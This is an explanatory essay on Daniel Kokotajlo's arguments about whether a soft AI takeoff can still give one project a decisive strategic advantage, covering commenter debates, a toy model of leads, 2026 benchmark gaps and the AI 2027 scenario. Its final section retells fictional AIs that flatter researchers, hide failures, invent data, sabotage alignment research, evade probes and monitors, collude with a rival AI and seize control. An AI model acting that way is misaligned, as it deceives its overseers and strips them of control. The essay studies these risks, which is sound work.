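# Daniel Kokotajlo on soft takeoff, decisive strategic advantage and ignored warnings

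## The 2019 argument that gradual progress can still let one project dominate

Daniel Kokotajlo is an AI forecaster who left OpenAI and now leads the AI Futures Project, which published the scenario AI 2027 in 2025. Much of his work concerns *takeoff*, the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it, and whether one company, state or AI system could end that period able to dominate the rest.

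In a hard takeoff, one system quickly gets far ahead of everything else. In a soft takeoff, progress is continuous and many projects share in it. "Fast" and "slow" are used more loosely for roughly the same distinction. The philosopher Nick Bostrom reserved "slow" for takeoffs lasting decades or centuries, according to the research group AI Impacts. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher then at OpenAI, proposed in 2018 calling a takeoff slow if world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. The term *decisive strategic advantage* also comes from Bostrom. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* quotes his definition, a lead in technology and other resources large enough "to achieve complete world domination", whether or not the holder uses it.

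Christiano expected a soft takeoff, in which very powerful AI would transform the economy some years before incredibly powerful AI arrived. Many people found this reassuring. Rivals would stay roughly level, since they could buy, copy or steal what the front-runner had and could band together against it. There would also be *warning shots*, harmful or alarming events short of catastrophe that show a danger clearly enough to act on. *Misconceptions about continuous takeoff* (2019) argues that if each AI system is only slightly more capable than earlier ones, including those that monitor it, developers can catch a system that pursues the wrong goal, shut it down and repair its successors. Christiano also thought that people who were not yet worried might well start to worry as AI came closer to human level, as Bergal reported in *Paul Christiano on the safety of future AI systems* (2019).

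Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, argued against the claim about rivals. He wrote the post in a hurry, for a blog-writing day at a summer fellowship, and labelled it an argument by analogy. In January 2021 he withdrew one of its central steps in his *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*. Grace (2018), in *Will AI see sudden progress?*, had already accepted that someone could take over without a sudden jump in technology, but thought this less likely than a takeover that followed a jump.

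Kokotajlo granted Christiano's slogan for the future, "like the Industrial Revolution but 10x-100x faster", but still put the chance at 30% or more that a single project, or a single AI, will be able to gain a decisive strategic advantage if it chooses. This estimate was a judgement and was not based on a calculation. He worried that a misaligned AI (one pursuing goals other than those its developers intended) might conquer the world from inside the leading project, though he did not expect a group of humans to do so. He hoped that a project with a well-aligned AI might hold back and use its power for something like helping the United Nations enforce a ban on unauthorised projects.

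### How large a lead would be enough

Kokotajlo uses Elo ratings from chess to describe how big a lead must be. A player rated $D$ points higher wins with probability of about $1/(1+10^{-D/400})$, so a 400-point gap means winning about 90% of the time. Applying the scale to states at war, he guesses that Germany in 1939 stood about 400 points above Poland, and Poland at least 400 above Luxembourg. He puts the Axis powers in 1941 about 300 points below the rest of the world combined, which by the formula gives them roughly a 15% chance of winning.

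He also thinks the Germany of 1939 stood about 400 points above the entire world of 1910. He claims more generally that on several occasions in the last 300 years, the strongest state could have beaten the whole world as it was 30 years earlier.

Kokotajlo says he is no historian, and his evidence is mostly about weapons. Iron-hulled steamships made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860, newer ships made those steamships obsolete a decade or so later, and this continued through the Dreadnought and beyond. By "obsolete" he means that one ship of the new type could defeat the entire combined fleet of the old. In a dogfight between aircraft built 30 years apart, he says, only ammunition would limit the newer side. He also points to colonialism, in which small, technologically advanced nations regularly beat sprawling empires. He argues that any of the great powers of 1910 could have taken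 all of Africa, Asia and South America if the others had not stood in the way.

The colonial record shows what a large lead does to people outside the leading group of states, but it contains no case of one state getting 30 years ahead of the others in that group. Kokotajlo concedes that there were always at least a few nations at the leading edge, and that they kept each other in check. A commenter on the post made the same point about battleships. As the commenter remembered the era, a lead in design gave little lasting advantage, because every power with the necessary shipyards switched to the new type and the arms race began again from scratch. The history therefore gives decent support to the claim that a 30-year lead would be overwhelming, at least in battle, but very little to the claim that anyone could get one.

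Another commenter questioned the thirty-year figure because it came from looking at the largest states, which were already not far from the size of the world. An AI project spending a billion dollars a year was about 1/100,000 of the world economy and would presumably need a much longer lead. Kokotajlo agreed that the figure should depend on size. He guessed that the Estonia of 2020 could probably take over the world of 1920, but was less sure about the world of 1970. He denied, however, that income is a good measure of how close someone is to conquest, citing Hernán Cortés, who landed in Mexico with less than 1/100,000 of the region's income and population and ruled it three years later.

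If a project needs a 30-year lead at the old pace of progress to dominate, it needs fewer calendar years when progress is faster. The leader's power comes from the amount of progress separating it from everyone else, so when progress runs ten times faster, a three-year lead is enough. At a hundred times faster, the lead can be 0.3 years, or a little under four months.

### How one project might pull ahead

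Kokotajlo kept hearing the objection that nobody could open up such a gap without innovating faster than the rest of the world combined. He answers with a toy model in which each project makes discoveries at its own rate and decides whether to publish each one or *hoard* it for its own use. A project can use its own hoard plus everything anyone has published.

Suppose the rest of the world publishes 100 discoveries a year, the leading project hoards 10 a year and the second-best hoards 8. After five years the leader can use 550 discoveries and the runner-up 540. The leader can use more discoveries than any other project, even though it made fewer than a tenth of them. Both projects can use the published discoveries, so the gap between them is the difference between their hoards, which grows by two every year. This gap is a *lead in ideas*, the number of extra discoveries the leader can use.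 The leads in the previous section were *leads in clock time*, the time the rival needs to reach the leader's current position.

Kokotajlo adds that a project's rate of discovery should rise with the number of discoveries it can already use, because AI helps with AI research. He gives no equation, but in the simplest version each project hoards new discoveries at a rate $k$ times the number it can use. The gap $G$ between the two projects then follows $dG/dt = kG$, so a small early lead in ideas grows exponentially.

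All this assumes that a project can keep its discoveries to itself. Kokotajlo lists several ways they get out, including leaks, spies, and selling or using a technology in a way that makes it easy to copy. He argues that leaks and successful spying will not become 10 to 100 times more frequent just because research speeds up that much. In a soft takeoff, people would be much the same, and they would still work in companies and governments over more or less the same internet. He was not confident whether new technology would make spying easier or harder, and wanted someone to study it. As an example, he points to the Soviet Union, which had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still needed four more years to build its first atomic bomb.

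But the bomb is an awkward precedent for AI. Soviet engineers had to build an industry to produce the explosive material regardless of what their spies stole, while a thief who copies a trained AI model can run it on any suitable computers. One commenter suggested that theft might help less in a fast takeoff, because three years, or 0.3 years, may be too short for a slower team to learn to use stolen code as skilfully as the team that wrote it. Another answered that learning would probably speed up along with everything else. Leading projects may also be unable to keep spies out. Kokotajlo has since told the interviewer Luisa Rodriguez that security experts at major AI labs think the Chinese Communist Party has probably already penetrated those labs.

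In August 2025, commenting on LessWrong under Tom Davidson's essay *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*, Kokotajlo was still defending the claim about leaks. Davidson asked why copying a technology should speed up any less than inventing it, given that the copier starts with more clues. Kokotajlo was imagining superhuman AI on one side and unassisted human engineers on the other, while Davidson assumed both sides had similar AI. Kokotajlo agreed that if the other countries had such AI too, technology might spread almost 100 times faster. This seems to me a larger concession than he treated it as, because rivals in a soft takeoff are by definition not far behind.

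Kokotajlo answered that even a small lag can mean a large gap in ability. If the follower's AI is six months behind, it will copy faster than humans can, but more slowly than the leader invents. His argument therefore depends heavily on how quickly technology spreads. RAND, the American policy research organisation, also names the speed of diffusion as the main uncertainty for those who expect early leads in AI to erode.

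Kokotajlo mentions one historical attempt at hoarding, and it failed. England passed laws to keep its early industrial technology at home, but spies and entrepreneurs smuggled blueprints and expertise past customs officials. He finds this unsurprising, because a whole economy leaks far more than a single AI project. That is plausible, but he still has no example of hoarding that worked for long enough.

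A project that keeps its advances secret still needs money. Kokotajlo pointed to DeepMind, which had never turned a profit and was losing its parent company about a billion dollars a year. He saw no reason why the pressure to earn money should grow 10 to 100 times stronger, and thought a leading project could survive for about five years on money from investors, a parent company or a government. The commenter Wei Dai doubted this, arguing that in an economy growing that fast, AI research would absorb so much of total output that not even Google could fund a leading project without short-term profits. Kokotajlo came to see the force of this objection, since anyone who could afford such a project one year would be poor compared with the next year's investors. A company might still sell the use of its AI without revealing how it works, as Google does with its search engine, or a government might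 tax the booming economy and give the money to a project that keeps everything secret.

### The six-month example

Kokotajlo closes by sketching how this might happen. Early in the takeoff, the leading AI companies "go quiet". Some get huge investments, or governments nationalise them. They keep using public research while hoarding their own. The front-runner is a year ahead of the second-best project, a gap he considers normal for technology projects. Spying, sales and leaks then cut the lead to six months. By then, he writes, progress is so fast that six months are like 15 to 150 years of the Industrial Revolution, and it is "at least reasonably likely" that the leader could take over the world.

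The arithmetic is wrong. Half a year at 10 to 100 times the speed is worth 5 to 50 years.

| Lead in clock time | Worth at 10x | Worth at 100x |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 30 years | 300 years |
| 1 year | 10 years | 100 years |
| 6 months | 5 years | 50 years |

With a threshold of 30 years, a six-month lead is enough only if progress runs at least 60 times faster than in the Industrial Revolution. At the low end of the range, six months is equivalent to only five years, and nothing in the naval or colonial evidence suggests that a state five years ahead could conquer the world. Even the mistaken figure of 15 years would have missed the threshold. His other example, a three-year lead, meets the threshold at every speed in the range, but it requires years of good secrecy, whereas he described the six-month lead as surviving leaks and spies. In the 2025 discussion *Could one country outgrow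 the rest of the world*, he did the conversion correctly, equating six months at 100x with 50 years. He also suggested that a military lead of 20 years might be decisive, or 40 for anyone who doubted that 20 was enough. A threshold of 20 years would lower the required speed to 40x.

### Coalitions and supply lines

If one project did keep its secrets, the others could unite and exclude it from what they share, as countries could have done to a successful hoarder during the Industrial Revolution. Kokotajlo replies that such a coalition would be harder to form than a trade embargo, because AI progress comes largely from rare, smart individuals talking face to face. He adds that a successful coalition is just another project, so one project would still have the advantage. This second reply nearly makes his conclusion true by definition, and the conclusion is much less alarming if most of the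 world's economy can count as one project. Kokotajlo recognized this problem and answered that even a broad AI coalition would leave control with a few people.

Christiano disagreed in the comments. He expected a coalition to look much like the world economy, and thought that computing power, energy, data and other software drive most AI progress. He also rejected the toy model, arguing that companies routinely pay to use each other's private technology, so a project that refuses to trade gives up revenue it could have spent on growing and soon falls behind those that sell. Kokotajlo answered that this holds in the long run, but that a project with rich backers can hoard its technology for several years, as militaries do. He added that a coalition would need something like a universal embargo to stop the leader from using the coalition's published research, and that with that much political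 power it could annex the leader or shut it down.

Christiano and Kokotajlo ended up closer than they began. Christiano accepted that a major world power could pull ahead technologically and easily win a war, over shorter and shorter periods as progress accelerates, but he doubted that a company could do the same. Kokotajlo agreed that a decisive strategic advantage is significantly more likely when a state is involved.

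The other objection was about Germany in 1939. A commenter argued that if the whole country were moved to 1910, its ability to make war would collapse almost at once, because the trade and supply lines it relied on would not exist yet. Tsarist Russia, for example, could not have sold it what the Soviet Union sold it until 1941. Kokotajlo thought the Germans would overrun western Europe before their economy failed, then use the industry they found there, or rebuild their own in a year or two and conquer the world after that. The commenter replied that Germany had gone to war without enough fuel and munitions in reserve, that the Europe of 1910 could not have produced the fuel and steel to make up the difference, and that the tanks would have run out of petrol. Kokotajlo wrote, "Hmmm, well maybe you are right," and called himself an armchair general.

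The same commenter brought up Afghanistan, where the United States invaded a country whose serious weapons mostly dated from the war that ended in 1989, and still met political defeat. Kokotajlo accepted the example but didn't know what it implied for AI. It shows at least that winning battles doesn't guarantee control of a country, and the Elo comparison measures only the ability to win battles.

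The supply-line objection applies only partly to AI. A leading project would develop in its own time, with its chip makers and power stations around it, so the sudden collapse that the commenter predicted for a Germany sent back in time has no direct counterpart. But other people own many of those suppliers and can refuse to work with the project. In 2025 Davidson gave the example of ASML, the Dutch company that makes the most advanced chip-making machines, which could wait six months and work with the runner-up instead. Kokotajlo thought a project with superhuman AI would get round a supplier that refused, by buying the company, hacking it or outbidding it for its own parts, though he agreed that ASML was about the hardest case anyone could find.

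## The mistake Kokotajlo found in his argument, and what survived it

Kokotajlo promised his commenters an improved version of the 2019 post and found the mistake while writing it. The mistake was in his argument that a leading project could keep its lead for several years. He had measured the lead in ideas when he argued that it would grow, but in clock time when he argued that it would be enough. Commenters had criticized the claim in several ways, but by his account in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, none of them had noticed this mistake.

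When research speeds up, the same number of hoarded ideas gives a project a shorter lead in years. If everyone makes discoveries ten times faster, a project needs ten times as many hoarded ideas to stay three years ahead.

### Two cars and a strong wind

In the corrected toy model, each project still makes discoveries in proportion to the number of ideas it can already use. In the first case, every project hoards all its ideas. Kokotajlo compares the leader and its rival to two identical cars accelerating up a motorway ramp, one three seconds behind the other. The distance between them grows, but the second car still passes every point three seconds after the first. Likewise, the leader gets further ahead in ideas, but its lead in clock time stays fixed.

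Now suppose the leader makes only 10% of its new ideas in-house and takes the other 90% from public research. This is like a strong wind that pushes both cars equally and supplies 90% of the leading car's acceleration. The distance between the cars still grows slightly, but both cars soon go so much faster that the time gap between them shrinks dramatically.

Suppose, using illustrative numbers that are not Kokotajlo's, that the leader gains 100 ideas a year at the old pace, so a three-year lead is 300 ideas. If the pace rises to 1,000 ideas a year and the gap stays at 300, the lead shrinks to 0.3 years. Kokotajlo's conjecture requires a lead of 30 years at the old pace or three years at the new one, which is 3,000 ideas either way. The leader therefore has a tenth of what it needs both before and after the speed-up. Faster progress shortens the lead a project needs, but if the gap in ideas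 stays the same, it shortens the lead the project has by the same factor.

So the leader has to make its gap in ideas ten times larger. Let $G$ be the gap, $s$ the share of the leader's new ideas that it makes in-house, and $k$ the rate at which its pace of progress grows. If the rival is equally good at turning old ideas into new ones, only in-house work widens the gap, and $dG/dt = skG$. By the time the pace has risen by a factor of $M$, the gap has therefore risen by a factor of $M^s$. Starting from 300 ideas, this gives:

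| In-house share | Lead at 10x the old pace | Lead at 100x the old pace |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 3,000 ideas, or 3 years | 30,000 ideas, or 3 years |
| 30% | 600 ideas, or 7 months | 1,190 ideas, or 6 weeks |
| 10% | 380 ideas, or 4.5 months | 475 ideas, or 17 days |

With full hoarding, the leader reaches 3,000 ideas at ten times the old pace and far more at higher speeds, but with a 10% share it doesn't reach 500 even at a hundred times the old pace. Kokotajlo says that keeping a three-year lead through a soft takeoff would be almost as hard as stretching a three-year lead into a 30-year one during the twentieth century.

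The table underestimates how fast a leader pulls ahead when its rivals do little private research. If they keep nothing private, the gap grows by everything the leader discovers in-house. At 1,000 ideas a year, a leader with a 10% share adds 100 a year and needs 27 years to widen its lead from 300 ideas to 3,000. At 10,000 ideas a year, it needs 2.7 years. A small in-house share can therefore be enough, but only at the very top of Kokotajlo's speed range and against rivals with almost no private research.

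Kokotajlo had also listed forces that might lengthen a lead. A project known to be ahead attracts talent and investment, more users bring it more data, and a big company can lobby for rules that keep competitors out. He had thought these forces were, if anything, stronger than leaks and lost sales, but after he saw the mistake he thought they would have to be very strong.

One commenter asked whether the ability to dominate should depend on the lead in ideas at all. Kokotajlo answered "Maybe", called his model "a bit janky", and said he would love to see data showing that the years needed for dominance have fallen as fast as discovery has sped up. Without such data, the constant threshold of 3,000 ideas is an assumption. Another commenter doubted that ideas are interchangeable, because each new capability tends to bring a burst of easy discoveries and then slow down. If so, a project might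 be level with its rivals overall and still have an overwhelming advantage in one very important capability.

### What he kept and what he added

Kokotajlo still believed that faster progress shortens the lead a project needs and that technological leads of 0.3 to 3 years are reasonably common, though he said he had thought about these claims only briefly and had not investigated them in detail. A commenter argued that the post's central claim had also survived, since the correction only adjusted the timing. Kokotajlo agreed that a soft takeoff can still lead to a decisive strategic advantage. But he thought the argument now pointed to "something close to the opposite conclusion", because the more widely progress is spread, the more strongly the automatic shrinking of leads works against any one project. The correction therefore removes the main reason he had given for expecting a project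 to gain such an advantage.

He also still expected leaks and spying to speed up less than research. He thought this would certainly help the leader, but he couldn't tell whether it would outweigh the shrinking. He predicted that dominance was "probably" more likely this time than in the past.

His main new suggestion was that progress might be very unevenly spread. He thought it would probably be enough for a single corporation to do 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years. In the table above, a 30% share falls well short of 3,000 ideas at either speed, because the rival is just as productive. If the rivals keep nothing private, the leader reaches 3,000 in nine years at 1,000 ideas a year and in under one year at 10,000. His guess therefore holds only if progress is very fast and rivals are weak, or if the corporation's share keeps rising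 during the takeoff.

Christiano had already conceded that a major power could pull ahead and win a war, and Kokotajlo suggests in his review that the two had been talking past each other about companies. Kokotajlo imagined a company taking over the United States government through lobbying and activism boosted by AI, and "maybe some skullduggery", rather than fighting it. Usually, AI systems would have taken over the company first.

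His evidence that small groups can capture large states comes from his 2020 post on the conquistadors. Cortés landed in 1519 with about 500 men, took the Aztec emperor hostage in his own palace, and absorbed a Spanish force twice the size of his own that had come to arrest him. In the final assault on the capital he had about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 local allies. Francisco Pizarro arrived in Inca territory in 1532 with 168 soldiers and seized the emperor at a meeting the emperor had attended under a promise of peace. Afonso de Albuquerque, usually with about a thousand Portuguese soldiers, captured ports around the Indian Ocean from enemies who sometimes had more cannons than he did. Kokotajlo attributes these successes to somewhat better technology combined with better strategy and diplomacy, which the Europeans had learned from earlier conquests.

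Readers objected that disease explained much of the conquerors' success. Kokotajlo replied that smallpox reached the Aztecs only after Cortés had already made much progress, that it struck his allies as well, and that it played no part in Albuquerque's victories. This answers the objection for Albuquerque, but he only wanted to hold ports, not rule the empires behind them. Pizarro arrived amid a civil war and a plague, and Cortés needed tens of thousands of allies who hated Aztec rule. The cases show that a group can win control without a 30-year lead by using other people's forces. They are weaker evidence of how often this works, and Kokotajlo admitted that he had first heard of Albuquerque on the morning he wrote the post.

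By 2021 he also cared less about dominance and more about the *point of no return*, after which people can no longer change how the transition to advanced AI turns out. *The date of AI Takeover* defines it as the day when those working to prevent disaster lose the ability to reduce the risk significantly. That day might come years before any AI system takes control.

In *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* (2020), he argued that it might also come before AI noticeably speeds up the world economy. To transform the economy, AI has to be cheap enough to replace workers everywhere, and companies have to build factories and get past regulators. A single system that costs a million dollars a day to run could still be the power behind a political faction. A misaligned AI might only need to persuade the authorities that a faulty safety method had worked, and many respected people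 would probably be telling them so already. States could also be hoarding their best AI in a kind of cold war, so little of it would reach the market. He cites European empires as a precedent, since by 1700 they ruled most of the Americas and dominated the world's oceans while world output was still on roughly its ancient trend.

He therefore proposed defining a slow takeoff by conditions before the point of no return rather than by economic growth. Takeoff is slower to the extent that there are warning shots, AI systems differ from one another, many people are worried about the risk, progress is spread over many projects, and the world has become strange. This definition fits his worries better than a growth rate does, but it is much harder to test, because people might pass a point of no return without noticing, while anyone can check whether world output has doubled in four years.

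### The gaps between AI developers in 2026

Whether one project can dominate still depends partly on how far ahead the leader is and how much of its progress comes from its own work. Outsiders can measure the lead, at least for models that companies have released.

On 27 October 2026 Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, launched a new version of its Intelligence Index, a combined score for coding, science, office work and general ability. Anthropic's best model scored 58, OpenAI's 57 and Google's 50. A day later Google took first place with 59 (Artificial Analysis, *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*, 2026). By mid-November Anthropic was in front again with 65 (Artificial Analysis, *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*). OpenAI's new model was second, five points above its predecessor, which puts it at about 62 (Artificial Analysis, *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*,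 2026). Google's next release came third with 61 (Artificial Analysis, *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon*, 2026).

First place thus changed hands twice in three weeks. Anthropic's margin over OpenAI grew from one point to about three, while the spread across the three companies halved from eight points to four. These differences are small, and even the scores of unchanged models moved by a point between October and November. Results were similar on a second index, from the research group Epoch AI. Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* on 23 October that Anthropic and OpenAI were tied for first on that index, with Google closer to the front than at any time since February. None of the three American companies had a public lead this autumn close to 0.3 years, the shortest lead that Kokotajlo thought might be decisive.

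The best Chinese models are further behind, and how far depends on the test. In spring 2026 CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, put DeepSeek V4 about eight months behind the leading American models. In July Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) suggested that Moonshot's Kimi K3 might have eliminated much of a lead that others had estimated at six to twelve months.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the lag as the number of days between the release of each open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run) and that of the first publicly available proprietary model with at least the same score. Kimi K3 was 95 days behind, and its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 64 days behind when Moonshot released the weights on 4 November. By 3 December no better open-weight model had appeared, and the lag had grown to 93 days.

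In cybersecurity the lag is longer. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* bases its estimate on GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model on Epoch AI's index of cyber skills. *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), by the British and American government testers UK AISI and CAISI, also found Kimi K3 significantly below the newest leading models. This gives some support to the commenter who thought an advantage in one important capability could matter more than an overall lead.

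The choice of tests can also change the measured gap. When Artificial Analysis switched to its new index, the gap between the best proprietary model and Kimi K3.1 Pro went from 3 points to 12, though neither model had changed. The new index relies mostly on private questions or answers, so developers have less chance to train on them. It also includes harder scientific work, where Kimi did especially badly. Less than three weeks earlier, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the Chinese state newspaper China Daily, had put the gap at about 3%, the smallest on record.

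Kokotajlo's toy model suggests that if AI research is speeding up, followers' lag in days should shrink if most research is public and stay about the same if the leaders keep nearly all of it private. In Raschka's figures, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind in 2024, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind in early 2025, and the two Kimi models were 95 and 64 days behind in 2026. The Chinese lag at release has shrunk since early 2025, which fits the idea that research spreads. But that is only three models from two companies, and Amazon's open-weight model Ergo was 175 days behind when it came out on 1 December. On public evidence, the leads at the top are short and Chinese developers have been catching up, with a partial reversal since early November.

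All of these figures depend on what companies choose to release, and when. Before 30 September, Google had gone more than seven months without a proprietary model above its smaller Flash class. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reports that Google's new model then scored 53 on the old index, 23 points above its last model of that kind and level with OpenAI's best. Google's public models in August would have made it look far behind. Google gave the new model only to selected users at first, and did the same with Gemini 4 Carbon a month later. Outside testers had Moonshot's model at least eight days before anyone could download it. Raschka adds that companies may have reached these scores earlier with private models.

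The in-house share is even harder to observe. Two models can get the same score whether one developer copied the other's discovery or each reached the result independently. The evaluator METR, which saw internal data, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as in 2024 and 2025, but a figure for one company doesn't show how far ahead of the others it is or how much of its progress they could reproduce. A company that had "gone quiet" as Kokotajlo imagined in 2019 would release its best work late or not at all, so public scores would understate its lead.

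## Warning signs and the race with China in AI 2027

A company can keep signs that its best AI has gone wrong hidden from outsiders. In *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), staff at OpenBrain, a fictional American company, find such signs while a Chinese rival is close behind.

Kokotajlo and his four co-authors wrote AI 2027 one period at a time, asking what would happen next, until they reached an ending. They scrapped the draft and started again several times. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. The first ending they finished, in which OpenBrain keeps racing, followed what seemed most plausible to them. They then added a slowdown ending to show how humans might stay in control from the same starting point.

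Kokotajlo and his co-authors call AI 2027 a forecast and say they do not endorse many of the choices in either ending, though they think slowing down is better than racing. When they published it in April 2025, they considered 2027 the most likely year for AGI, meaning AI that matches people at almost all intellectual work. Their medians were somewhat later because they also gave weight to a long tail of later dates. Eli Lifland, a co-author, had a median of 2030 for an AI that could do all the coding of a top engineer. They say the scenario mostly extends existing trends until the end of 2026, and warn that the leap in 2027 could plausibly go five times slower or faster.

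### The lead over China

In late 2025 OpenBrain's competitors are three to nine months behind. In mid-2026 DeepCent, the leading Chinese developer, is about six months behind, and China has about 12% of the world's AI computing power. OpenBrain uses its AI mainly to speed up its own research. AI 2027 measures the speedup with a *progress multiplier*. At a multiplier of 1.5, a week of research with AI achieves as much as a week and a half without it. The multiplier covers only better algorithms, to which AI 2027 attributes about half of AI progress, with the rest coming from more computing power.

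In February 2027 Chinese spies steal Agent-2's weights, the file of numbers that makes up the trained model. They use an insider's credentials to copy about 4% of the file from each of some 25 servers, in under two hours. An AI monitor detects the transfer, and the United States retaliates with cyberattacks, but these do little damage because DeepCent has moved much of its work to an isolated site.

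| Date | OpenBrain's AI | Progress multiplier | DeepCent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Agent-1 | 1.5 | About six months behind by mid-year |
| January 2027 | Agent-2 | 3 | Steals Agent-2 in February |
| March 2027 | Agent-3, a superhuman coder | 4 | Is getting Agent-2 to run efficiently |
| June 2027 | Agent-3 | 10 | |
| August 2027 | Agent-3 | 25 | Two months behind, with a multiplier of 10 |
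| September 2027 | Agent-4 | 50 | Two months behind |
| November 2027, race ending | Agent-5 | 250 | Three months behind |
| December 2027, race ending | Superintelligence | 2,000 | |

In *Takeoff Forecast*, Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) explain the reasoning behind the multipliers. They guess how long humans alone would need to get from one milestone to the next, then shorten that time to allow for AI help. A superhuman coder makes coding a hundred times faster but research only about five times faster (four in the story), because people still have to choose experiments and wait for results. Getting from that coder to an AI as good as the best human researchers would probably take humans alone about four years, but less than four months with AI help.

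The later steps would take humans 19 and 95 years by their median guesses, so the story's timing depends heavily on very large multipliers. If the superhuman coder arrives in March 2027, their median date for superintelligence is April 2028, four months later than in the race ending. Their 80% interval runs from June 2027 to beyond 2100.

DeepCent's lag behind OpenBrain falls from six months to two between mid-2026 and August 2027, but OpenBrain's lead in ideas grows. A six-month lead at a progress multiplier of 1.5 equals nine months of ordinary algorithmic progress. OpenBrain's multiplier rises from 10 in June 2027 to 25 in August, so a two-month lead then equals between 20 and 50 months. Kokotajlo's analogy of two cars in a strong wind follows the same pattern, except that in AI 2027 theft also shortens the lead.

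### What OpenBrain's staff notice

| Date | What people see | Who sees it | How sure they are | What they do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2025 | Agent-1 flatters researchers and, in a few rigged demonstrations, hides evidence of failure | Alignment team | They can't tell whether its good behaviour is deep or shallow | Keep testing; the company later releases it |
| January 2027 | Agent-2 might be able to escape, copy itself and evade detection | Safety team | They have evidence of the ability, but not of any wish to use it | Withhold it from the public and use it for research |
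| April 2027 | Agent-3 covers up failures and, before honesty training, sometimes invents data | Safety team | Incidents become rarer, but it may just be lying better | Patch the behaviour and carry on |
| July 2027 | With extra training, Agent-3-mini gives amateurs detailed instructions for a bioweapon | Outside evaluators | The results are preliminary but alarming | The company releases it a week later, keeping it on its own servers |
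| September 2027 | Agent-4 seems to sabotage alignment research | Agent-3, then alignment researchers | They have a pattern of anomalies but no proof | Researchers write a memo; leaders keep using Agent-4 |
| October 2027 | The memo reaches the New York Times | The public, Congress and foreign governments | Researchers still disagree | The government sets up a joint oversight committee, which votes |

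Until September, OpenBrain can respond to warning signs by patching a model or delaying its release, without slowing its own research much. With Agent-4, the safety team asks for the first time for a response that would slow that research considerably. The team wants to shelve Agent-4, the company's best researcher, and go back to Agent-3, using it to design a more transparent system.

Agent-3 finds that adding random noise to copies of Agent-4 improves their performance on some alignment tasks. Noise would normally make a model worse, so Agent-4 may have been trying to do those tasks badly. Probes, which are detectors trained to recognise bad behaviour from a model's internal activity, suggest that Agent-4 often thinks about deception and AI takeover, even during unrelated work. The team has also built deliberately misaligned models and found that its methods could not reliably detect or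 remove their scheming.

Less worried colleagues reply that probes give false alarms, and that Agent-4 could hardly do much harm in a secure data centre with Agent-3 watching. But Agent-4 is much smarter than Agent-3 and runs the company's cybersecurity. The narrator tells readers that Agent-4 is misaligned, while the characters have only the anomalies as evidence. The authors think it very plausible that a real company would not catch such an AI. The evidence sounds firmer in the shorter summary of AI 2027, where researchers discover before the leak that the AI has lied about its research. In the full story, they establish this only in the slowdown ending, after the vote.

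The leak causes an uproar. Congress issues subpoenas, foreign leaders demand a pause, and a fifth of Americans name AI as the country's most important problem. The White House, which also fears that OpenBrain is becoming too powerful, puts officials on the oversight committee alongside company leaders. The worried researchers ask the committee to stop all internal use of Agent-4. Their opponents argue that the evidence is inconclusive and that DeepCent is only two months behind. They say OpenBrain would lose its lead if it slowed down, unless the government attacked the Chinese project or negotiated a last-minute treaty. The chief executive proposes extra safety training and monitoring while the project continues at almost full speed.

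### One vote, two endings

The committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4 in the race ending and 6–4 to slow down and reassess in the slowdown ending, so two members changing sides would reverse the result.

After the vote to continue, OpenBrain makes some quick fixes and the warning signs disappear. Agent-4 is still misaligned, but more careful. It designs Agent-5 with the single goal of making the world safe for Agent-4. The alignment team grows more suspicious, but the company ignores its memos, as it ignored earlier ones. In November China offers large concessions for a pause, partly because its own experts have frightened its leader about misalignment. OpenBrain's leaders ask the President, "Why stop when we are winning?"

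Agent-5 soon becomes a trusted adviser throughout the government. The narrator says December 2027 was probably the last month in which people had a plausible chance of controlling their future. This is Kokotajlo's point of no return, and it passes at a time of great optimism. In 2029 the American and Chinese AIs arrange a peace treaty that serves their own goals. In mid-2030 the successor they created together kills almost everyone with biological weapons. By then most people have stopped listening to those who predicted disaster, because nothing terrible had happened for years.

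After the vote to slow down, OpenBrain cuts off the shared memory that copies of Agent-4 use to coordinate, and brings in dozens of outside researchers. The researchers question isolated copies about earlier work, and the copies contradict one another, which gives the company enough evidence to shut Agent-4 down. Its replacement, Safer-1, reasons in readable English but speeds up research only 20-fold, compared with 70-fold for Agent-4, and by December DeepCent has caught up.

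OpenBrain recovers because the President has used emergency powers to sell it most of the computing power of its five closest American competitors. Its share of the world total rises from 20% to 50%, five times DeepCent's. By April 2028 it has a superintelligent AI, Safer-4, which turns out to be aligned. DeepCent's misaligned AI then betrays the Chinese government in a secret deal with Safer-4, and the story ends with a world government under obvious American control. Most people live well, but a small committee controls the AIs, and AI 2027 calls it plausible that its members would keep that power permanently.

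Even in this ending, some people beg for more time to check Safer-4, since a mistake would be impossible to notice later, but OpenBrain overrides them because DeepCent is close behind. The gamble pays off only because the authors chose a hopeful outcome, and they acknowledge that this ending rests on optimistic technical assumptions.

### Why a small lead makes warnings easy to ignore

A simple calculation shows how the size of the lead affects the decision. Let $p$ be the chance that continuing with Agent-4 leads to an AI takeover, and $D$ the harm that would do. Let $r$ be the chance that a pause hands the lead to China, and $C$ the harm of that. If a pause would remove the danger from Agent-4, it is worthwhile when

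$$p > \frac{rC}{D}.$$

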